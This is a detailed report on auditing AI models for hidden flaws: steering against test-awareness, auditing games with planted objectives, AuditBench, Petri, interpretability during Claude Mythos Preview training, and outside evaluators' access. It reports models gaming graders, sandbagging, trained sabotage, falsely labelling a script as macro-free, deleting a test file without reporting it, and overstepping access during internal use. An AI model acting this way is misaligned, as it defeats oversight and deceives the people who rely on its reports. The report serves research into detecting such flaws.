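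Auditors can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic built four steering vectors from contrasting prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the other described it as simply having a conversation. Anthropic subtracted each vector from the model's activations at about a tenth of the activations' typical size, roughly the limit before the model's replies began to degrade. For comparison, it also steered with vectors built from unrelated sentences, such as ones about a train arriving or leaving.

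The testing-or-conversation vector had the clearest effect. It reduced stated awareness of being tested in automated audits and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers. The steered model behaved worse than unsteered Opus 4.5 but better than Sonnet 4.5. In separate tests for blackmail, framing someone for a crime and research sabotage, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every vector. Scores on biology questions didn't change significantly, so Anthropic found no evidence that the model was hiding knowledge.

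Anthropic gives two explanations for the increase, which the experiment can't tell apart. The model may be more willing to help with misuse with real users than in tests. Or suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case suppressing the suspicion removes a safeguard that would also work outside tests.

The near-zero results are also weaker than they look, because steering did not remove all of the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic checked the blackmail test with an activation oracle, which answers questions about a model's activations. With steering, the model almost never said it was being tested, but the oracle still found unstated awareness fairly often. The model may have behaved well partly because it still suspected a test.

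This kind of steering can have unpredictable effects in open models. Nayan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell by about 7.5 percentage points when they steered it towards "deployment" and rose by about the same amount when they steered it towards "evaluation", the opposite of the effect in Opus 4.6. Heidari and colleagues raised stated awareness by up to 1.5 points on a three-point scale, but strong steering at some layers made Qwen3-32B return empty replies.

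Nguyen and colleagues steered a model they had told to underperform. On questions about hazardous knowledge, the instruction cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering with the probe's direction recovered less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy. The best sparse autoencoder feature recovered 25 per cent, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 21 per cent, so much of the effect probably had nothing to do with awareness of being tested. Adding a line suggesting real use to the prompt recovered 83 per cent, but this might not work on a model that underperforms for its own reasons rather than because it was told to.

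### Making tests more realistic

The other remedy is to give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. In the NLA study, for example, one prompt was originally a multiple-choice chemistry question about identifying a compound. Claude kept the chemistry the same but rewrote the question as a message from someone who had just run the analysis in a lab and wanted help interpreting the result.

Rewriting prompts may make a model worse at saying which ones are tests without removing that information from its activations. Nayan and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B to tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. Rewriting the prompts lowered its accuracy from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, well below guessing, but a probe trained on the original prompts still separated the rewritten ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

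Singh and Chaudhary therefore combined the two remedies. On 200 prompts that models had confidently labelled as evaluations, rewriting alone changed the label 48 per cent of the time, steering alone 27 per cent, and the two together 71 per cent. However, a changed label doesn't show that the model would behave as it does in ordinary use.

The most realistic test prompts are requests that people have actually made. Anthropic reran 9,000 past requests from its staff to Claude Code, this time with Opus 4.6, and found no sabotage. By the rule of three, the sabotage rate on such requests could still be as high as 1 in 3,000. Ordinary requests also seldom give a model much incentive for sabotage, so tests that add one are still needed.

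Realistic tests of agents often use real tools and websites, where mistakes have consequences outside the test. In AISI's cybersecurity challenge, for example, agents with open internet access acted against real people and organisations.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

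Cutting off an agent's internet access protects outsiders, but it probably makes some tests easier to recognise. Testers can replace the internet with saved pages or simulated sites, but the agent may notice broken links, out-of-date content or a search engine that finds very little. Building a convincing substitute takes time, which Apollo did not have when it tested Opus 4.6.

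## Audits that combine several tools and are run by AI agents

Researchers have mostly tested the methods described so far one at a time, on questions whose answers they already knew. An auditor facing a new model has to choose among these methods without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with it. The closest thing to a controlled test of such an audit is an auditing game, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

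### A model that plays to its graders

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Developers often train a model with a reward model, a second model that scores its replies. The target model in the game had a hidden objective of doing whatever it predicted reward models would score highly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the target acquired this motive in two stages. It was first trained on documents about a made-up University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

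The auditors had to find the single objective behind the model's odd behavior, and three of the four human teams succeeded. Four teams are too few to show which tools work best, and no team can repeat the audit, because it would already know the answer.

Success in this game and its early successors depended on access to the training data. The Oxford documents stated the motive, so an auditor who searched the data for "reward model" would find them almost at once. Sparse autoencoders may have worked partly as another way to search the same data. In 2025, AI auditors could win with an autoencoder trained on the documents, but they failed with one trained on text that excluded them.

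Real flaws may not come with such an explanation. The data responsible might be extremely rare, or the model might have learned the motive from a combination of many examples that look harmless on their own.

### Repeating the game with AI auditors

AI agents can play the same auditing game many times, starting from scratch each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data. It won 13 per cent of its games, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

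If ten such agents worked independently, the chance that at least one would win is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

So if the researchers ran ten or more agents, the agents must often have made the same mistakes, or the step that combined their answers must have passed over some right ones. The researchers had also developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on a new one.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an agent could win without the training data. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game. They gave it different combinations of tools, including a sparse autoencoder and an NLA, which describes activations in words. They trained both tools on generic text without the Oxford documents.

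Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the NLA and less than 3 per cent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply and found explanations describing this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help, with or without the training data. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

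This is a clear improvement, although the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The NLA also had two advantages. It started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held some knowledge of the Oxford study. It may have detected an odd habit and drawn the explanation from that knowledge, not from the activation. That would still help an auditor but would be weaker evidence that the NLA can read motives. The researchers also placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not the motive, and an auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose.

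The auditing agents sometimes did worse when they had more data. Agents that could search only the first-stage data, which contained the Oxford documents, did better than agents that could search data from every stage. The latter assumed that the flaw came from the later stages and spent most of their time searching there.

### How the agents work, and 56 models to test them on

A single game gives little evidence about other flaws. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours. One model flatters every user, one quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another makes up citations about AI safety. The researchers implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave four models per behaviour.

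A blog post by Sheshadri and colleagues describes how the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, worked. The agent questioned the target, recorded its observations in a research log and kept a list of possible hidden behaviours. It tested these with new questions or whatever extra tool it had, and revised the list as it went. It then submitted up to ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. It audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

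| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
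| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools need no access to activations, but they need more control over the model's input than a chat window gives. For example, one target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the target. When it instead had the target write users' messages, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

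Tools that use activations had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Sometimes they helped a lot. On one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, ordinary chat succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder in 8 and an activation oracle in 14. Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper, succeeded in 15.

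The agent often made poor use of the information it had, so these results don't show that the activations lacked useful information. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only handled the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering was misleading because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. The agents also neglected good tools, never using text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

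A stronger auditor might do better with the same evidence, and the best tool probably depends on the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, auditors with only black-box access could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

### Speed, coverage and errors

Petri is Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits. It starts from a written scenario, such as an agent that discovers wrongdoing at work. An auditor model turns the scenario into a conversation with the model being tested, playing the user and faking the results of any tools. Petri then scores the transcript for worrying or strange behaviour.

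An earlier red-teaming agent from Bricken and colleagues held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how well this division of labour works. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

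The researcher classified all five models correctly. On its own, the automated audit caught only one of the three saboteurs, although its summaries and scores for individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two. The evidence got lost when Petri combined thousands of transcripts into one report and a set of averages. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is still only about 2.08.

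The human auditor succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Reading all 2,100 in two hours would have allowed about three seconds for each. A developer could probably fix part of this problem by reporting the worst cases as well as the averages. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. But it was harder than a real audit in one respect, because even the two harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have been exposed by their scores alone.

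Petri's coverage depends on its scenarios. In AuditBench, agents that read Petri's transcripts identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents using ordinary chat. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for the chat agents. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often. Anthropic added 70 scenarios in Petri 2.0 in January 2026, which should help, but new scenarios still have to be thought of individually.

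An auditor's own safety training can also cause errors. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing AI auditors, when asked to play a malicious user with catastrophic aims, either refuse or fail to draw out harmful behaviour. This makes the target model look safer than it is.

### Reading Claude Mythos Preview's activations before release

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows how a developer can use interpretability tools on a model whose flaws nobody planted. Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to transcripts from the model's training, at a scale it had not tried before.

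The researchers first listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), then found features for them. They regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

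The grouping step matters because every feature on the list adds false alarms. If 50 features activated independently, about 39 per cent of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag.

The pipeline caught one problem that a check of the finished work would have missed. In one training task, the model had to delete some files, but because of a bug it didn't have the deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. While the model was considering this workaround, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such solutions could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

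In another task, the model used macros after being told not to, then put a label in its script saying it had used none. The model never wrote anything about being graded, but the NLA's explanations described the label as a signal to possible checkers. Anthropic did not test whether such thoughts about a grader influenced the model's actions.

The two tools sometimes gave conflicting results. When the model deleted a test file and didn't report it, the NLA's explanations mentioned grading on about 10 per cent of the tokens, but the sparse autoencoder detected nothing related to grading. Anthropic is inclined to trust the NLA and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but the task's instructions mentioned a reward, so the NLA's explanations could simply reflect those instructions.

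Even a correctly labelled feature can be hard to interpret. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active while an early version of a model searched for login details it had not been given. Anthropic strengthened the feature, expecting the model to search more if the feature was causing the behaviour. Instead, the model searched less and refused more often. An active "wrongdoing" feature may therefore help restrain a model, and auditors need steering experiments like this one to find out whether it does.

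Anthropic notes that it ran these analyses on early versions, which may not behave like the final one, and that NLAs can invent details. It also reports that it had trouble tracing changes in behaviour during training to particular features, and sometimes learned more by searching the training data for key phrases.

### What a clean report is worth

AI agents let developers run far more tests than people could. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, and its experts read hundreds or thousands of them, roughly one in a hundred. The work still took experts many hundreds of hours. If a developer runs ten times as many tests for the next model, its staff must read ten times as much or rely more on automated summaries, which failed for two of the three saboteurs.

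How far a clean report can reassure a developer depends on how often the auditor misses things. Let *q* be the chance that a model has a serious flaw before the audit, and *d* the chance that the auditor finds a flaw if there is one. Ignoring false alarms,

P(flaw, given a clean report) = *q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

If *q* is 10 per cent, an auditor that finds 15 per cent of flaws, the best result with an NLA and no training data, lowers it only to 8.6 per cent. One that finds 58 per cent, the best result in AuditBench, lowers it to 4.5 per cent.

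Even these figures are probably too favourable. The AuditBench agent knew that every target had a planted behaviour, and it could make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and each wrong guess wastes time. AuditBench has no clean targets, so it measures missed flaws but not false alarms. The sabotage game gives some evidence on false alarms because it included two harmless models. The human auditor found some warning signs in them but put the chance of sabotage below 50 per cent for each.

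An AI auditor's reports also need to be checked. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' game, the target, the auditor and the grader were all Claude models. Models from one family might well share blind spots, so the grader could approve a flawed report because it makes the same mistake as the auditor. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until it agreed with them. This was a sensible precaution, but agreement on those 22 reports is weaker evidence that the grader is reliable than agreement on new ones would be.

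Developers could also mix models with planted flaws into their routine audits and see how many the auditor finds, much as in the sabotage game. This would test the whole process, including the human review, and they could repeat it whenever they changed the auditor.

More capable models should make better auditors. Panfilov and colleagues' red-teaming results suggest this, since stronger attackers broke more models. But the results also suggest that a better auditor may gain little if its target has improved just as much. AuditBench's main results come from one fairly small auditor and one base model, so they can't show whether auditors or their targets will improve faster.

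### Planted and natural flaws

Every success rate from these games depends on how the researchers planted the flaw. Averaged over all the tools, agents in AuditBench succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models that had learned a behaviour from documents and were trained less strongly not to confess it. They succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on models that had learned the same behaviours from example conversations and were trained more strongly not to confess them. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on that harder group.

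Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because researchers usually add them through brief, narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A flaw that develops gradually throughout training could leave fainter traces. But planted flaws can be harder to find when researchers train the model to deny them, as they often do, while natural flaws may be obvious. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, people noticed without an audit, and the hard part was finding the cause.

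Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a method for finding both planted and natural hidden behaviours. They lightly fine-tuned models on examples of a suspected behaviour, which revealed whether a model already had it in hidden form, even when the researchers didn't know what triggered it. This worked on planted behaviours in models with 8 to 14 billion weights and exposed some natural ones in models with 27 to 35 billion. An auditor still has to guess the behaviour, and the researchers have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

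Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment. For example, Anthropic reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely. Early versions later caused a few dozen significant incidents inside the company, such as publishing internal material or shutting down other people's computing jobs. Anthropic says it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them. Its automated audits had not closely imitated the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened. It has since added tests for such sessions, but says they remain difficult to evaluate fully outside real use.

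## What access outside evaluators need and what they get

Anthropic's auditors traced Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies to faulty training data because they could read the model's activations and search the data. Outside evaluators can rarely do either. They depend on the access the developer gives them, usually under a private contract.

### What each method needs

The table lists the minimum access an evaluator needs for each method. Casper and colleagues give a similar list and add a category called outside-the-box access, which covers information about how a developer built and uses a system, such as training data, source code and internal test results.

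| Method | Least access needed | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Send inputs and read outputs | Black-box |
| Probes | Read activations at one or more layers | Grey-box |
| Steering | Change activations while the model runs | Grey-box |
| NLAs | Read activations at one layer to use an NLA; have a copy of the model to train one | Grey-box to use, white-box to train |
| Gradient search | Compute gradients with respect to the input | White-box |
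| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen data | Grey-box or white-box |
| Searching the training data | Have the data, or a search tool for it | Outside-the-box |

Training an NLA takes so much access because both halves start as copies of the model under study. A developer could train one and let outside evaluators use it.

Fine-tuning has two labels because researchers classify it differently. Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box, and reserve "white-box" for cases where the evaluator can also choose what the training optimises. If an evaluator reports only "grey-box access", readers therefore can't tell whether the evaluator could fine-tune the model, which can matter more than anything else in the table.

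### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that outside evaluators need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. They pointed out that evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and that those who see only outputs can't separate the model from the filters around it. If a request for help with a weapon fails, the model may have refused, or it may have answered and had a filter block the reply. The second case is more worrying because anyone who gets past the filter gets the answer. A developer who knows the tests can also train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

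While lobbying the EU over its AI Act in 2021, Google said that other methods, such as testing a system's inputs and outputs, would always be better for checking its performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

The evidence since then is strongest for letting evaluators fine-tune or otherwise tamper with models, which revealed hazardous knowledge that prompts had missed. Access to training data can matter just as much, as the Russian replies showed.

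The case for letting outside evaluators read activations is weaker. On models trained to hide a goal, asking directly worked about as well as using a probe, and the best tools in AuditBench did not use activations. But an NLA clearly helped AI auditors without access to training data.

Casper and colleagues could fairly reply that a white-box evaluator can do everything a black-box evaluator can. But evaluators have limited time, and training probes leaves less of it for testing prompts. An evaluator with only a week would probably gain most from a helpful-only version of the model, full control over the conversation, token probabilities and some fine-tuning.

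Evaluators still need tools that examine a model's internals, even though asking the model a plain question can work as well as using a probe. Researchers know this because they had the access to try both. An evaluator who can only ask the question can't tell whether it still works on a new model.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level before.

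| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries to the model, its earlier versions and a helpful-only version; its written reasoning; the option to turn filters off | Fine-tuning, sampling controls, token probabilities and the filters' responses | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning with any objective, and direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, how the filters work and perform, and statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods and tool settings | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
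| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

The separation is useful because a developer can be generous with one kind of access and mean with another. Sometimes one can partly make up for another. Token probabilities, for example, can save a great deal of testing time. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous question with probability *p*. An evaluator who estimates *p* from *n* sampled replies has a relative error of about

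1 / √(*np*)

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular answer, an evaluator who can only sample replies needs a million of them to estimate that chance with a 10 per cent error. An evaluator who can see token probabilities can calculate it after running the prompt once. Token probabilities save less work for long answers, because a model can word them in many ways.

Charnock and colleagues note, however, that a hidden trigger may be very hard to find from outputs, even for an evaluator with the full training data. Detailed documents are also of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them.

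The access levels do not fully match their descriptions. The paper describes AL1 as "minimal information", yet AL1 includes details of the safety filters that the paper elsewhere classes as substantial. The paper says AL2 provides "substantial information", but AL2 adds nothing about the training data.

More access also brings security risks. Outsiders can use token probabilities to work out a model's internal dimensions, and evaluators can be hacked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage the risks of AL2 with existing safeguards. This seems reasonable, since companies have already offered most parts of AL2 at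 some point.

### What evaluators usually get

Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators usually had black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and had days rather than weeks to use it. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less to test it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. By that standard, the evaluators' access fell short of even AL1. AISI's later testing of Claude Opus 4.6 was similarly short, at three working days.

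Evaluators given three weeks or less can run existing tests but rarely have time to design new ones or rerun those that break. This is a particular problem with models that recognise standard tests. Longer evaluations can delay releases, and a model may change so much in four weeks that the results describe an outdated version. A developer could reduce the second problem by letting evaluators build their tests on an early version and run them a last time on the final one.

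Many outside evaluators have no special access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers share more, they can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the evaluators publish. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, based on how far an auditor has to take the company's word. It places the best current practice at the lowest level. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the top two levels.

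Public access is not enough for outsiders to repeat all of a developer's own tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal software or on very large computing budgets, and others on settings that the public interface doesn't offer. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. At the time of the analysis, outsiders could not use either model because Anthropic had shut both down to comply with a US government order.

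### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has since had much deeper access to information. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees' work at the company between 12 August and 29 October, a period of 57 weekdays, nearly three times the EU's 20. The team interviewed staff about fifteen times. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

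*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training metrics, the computing power used for each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. The list does not include any model's activations, gradients or weights. METR therefore had something like AL3 access to information, but its review was not a white-box test of a model.

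The terms of access changed between two outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of its report and other material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal risk report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the 2026 review, but it did not, and it made no redactions.

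In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still redact non-public information. In return, METR may disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether METR's findings depend on them.

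METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally true but rather misleading, which nobody outside the company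 could have known without the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What readers can and cannot check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can follow the argument from benchmarks, which gives a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They can also see that this estimate is fragile, since other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. They can look up the scores of released models but not those of internal ones. The internal scores matter because, as Mowshowitz notes, one could argue from public models alone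 that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

Readers can't check the evidence that METR relied on most, but METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. According to Mowshowitz, one gap is the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, which is much of what anyone would need to predict what happens next.

METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. This makes the redactions matter more, because readers have to trust a judgement as well as a measurement, and other experts can't offer a different interpretation of the same data.

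A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it could not give the committee the full report or the redacted information, because that information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

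Anthropic's stated reason has some merit, because if the data revealed how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the risk METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. Showing the full report to a few officials under confidentiality rules would avoid most of the danger of publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend doing this with regulators in some cases.

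Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors in other industries check clear claims against agreed standards, while the study of how humans might lose control of AI has no settled methods. In Cotra's view, researchers can't develop such methods if the evidence stays hidden and everyone relies on the judgement of a few insiders. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view, six weeks before METR published its assessment.

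Readers have some reason to trust METR because it has publicly criticized a developer's risk report. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. However, METR's record is a poor substitute for evidence that others can examine.

### What the law requires

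Companies that sign the voluntary EU Code agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues believe that their three levels match the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, but they accept that others may read the Code differently. The Code is more specific about monitoring after release, when signatories must give external evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to the reasoning those versions write out.

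The AI Act itself is binding. Under Article 92, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

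Article 92 does not mention weights, activations or gradients, so it is unclear how deep this access could go. The power also belongs to the Commission, so a university or nonprofit has no right to test a closed model unless the Commission appoints it.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Anthropic says it and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies. The news outlet Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until mid-2028.

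### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers who can't access a closed model's internals can study an open-weight model instead, and most of the experiments with tools that examine internals have used open-weight models. Anyone with enough hardware can apply every method in the table to these models except searching the training data, which developers rarely publish. Nobody can block publication of the results, and other researchers can repeat the work on the same weights.

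The best open-weight models are roughly 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. How much this matters depends on the speed of progress:

gap in capability = rate of progress × delay

If closed models are now improving twice as fast as before, a six-month lag behind them leaves as large a gap as a one-year lag used to. A dangerous ability could appear in a closed model but not in any model whose internals outsiders can examine.

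Findings may not carry over even between models of similar ability. Steering against awareness of being tested had opposite effects in Llama-3.1-8B and Opus 4.6. Both the models and the steering vectors differed, so it is unclear which caused the opposite effects. Closed services also have filters and monitors that the weights alone lack.

Methods transfer between models better than findings do. Researchers can develop a lie detector on open models, then use the same labelled transcripts to train a new detector for a closed model. But this requires the closed model's activations, which only the developer can provide.

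## Giving evaluators deep access without releasing the weights

A developer can let outsiders work with a model's activations, gradients and weights without giving them a copy of the model. How to do this safely depends on what the developer wants to protect. Developers mainly worry about theft of the weights, leaks of trade secrets and misuse of versions without safeguards.

### What developers are protecting

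*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains why developers guard the weights most closely. The weights combine the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Nobody would be monitoring how the thief used the model. RAND knew of at least one case in which a model among the most capable of its time had leaked permanently.

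Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the report, was more worried about future models. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Nevo thought it plausible that models would matter for national security within two years. Developers have since rated some of their own models as high-risk for biological and cyber misuse.

Trade secrets are harder to contain than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a developer's know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some of it can leak in a short conversation. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Evaluators who study a model's filters also learn how to get past them, so their notes would be useful to an attacker.

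Deep access can also reveal secrets indirectly. At each step, a model may score 100,000 possible tokens, but it computes all those scores from a single residual-stream vector with perhaps several thousand entries. The scores therefore follow a pattern that depends on the vector's width (its number of entries), and outsiders who see enough scores can infer that width. Anyone who can see the activations can simply count the entries. Knowing the width doesn't let anyone run or copy the model, but it may help a competitor estimate the model's size.

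### Protections and the tests they hamper

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attacker a developer can withstand. According to the talk *Security*, published by FAR.AI, SL1 stops amateurs, SL3 deals with cybercrime groups and malicious insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target.

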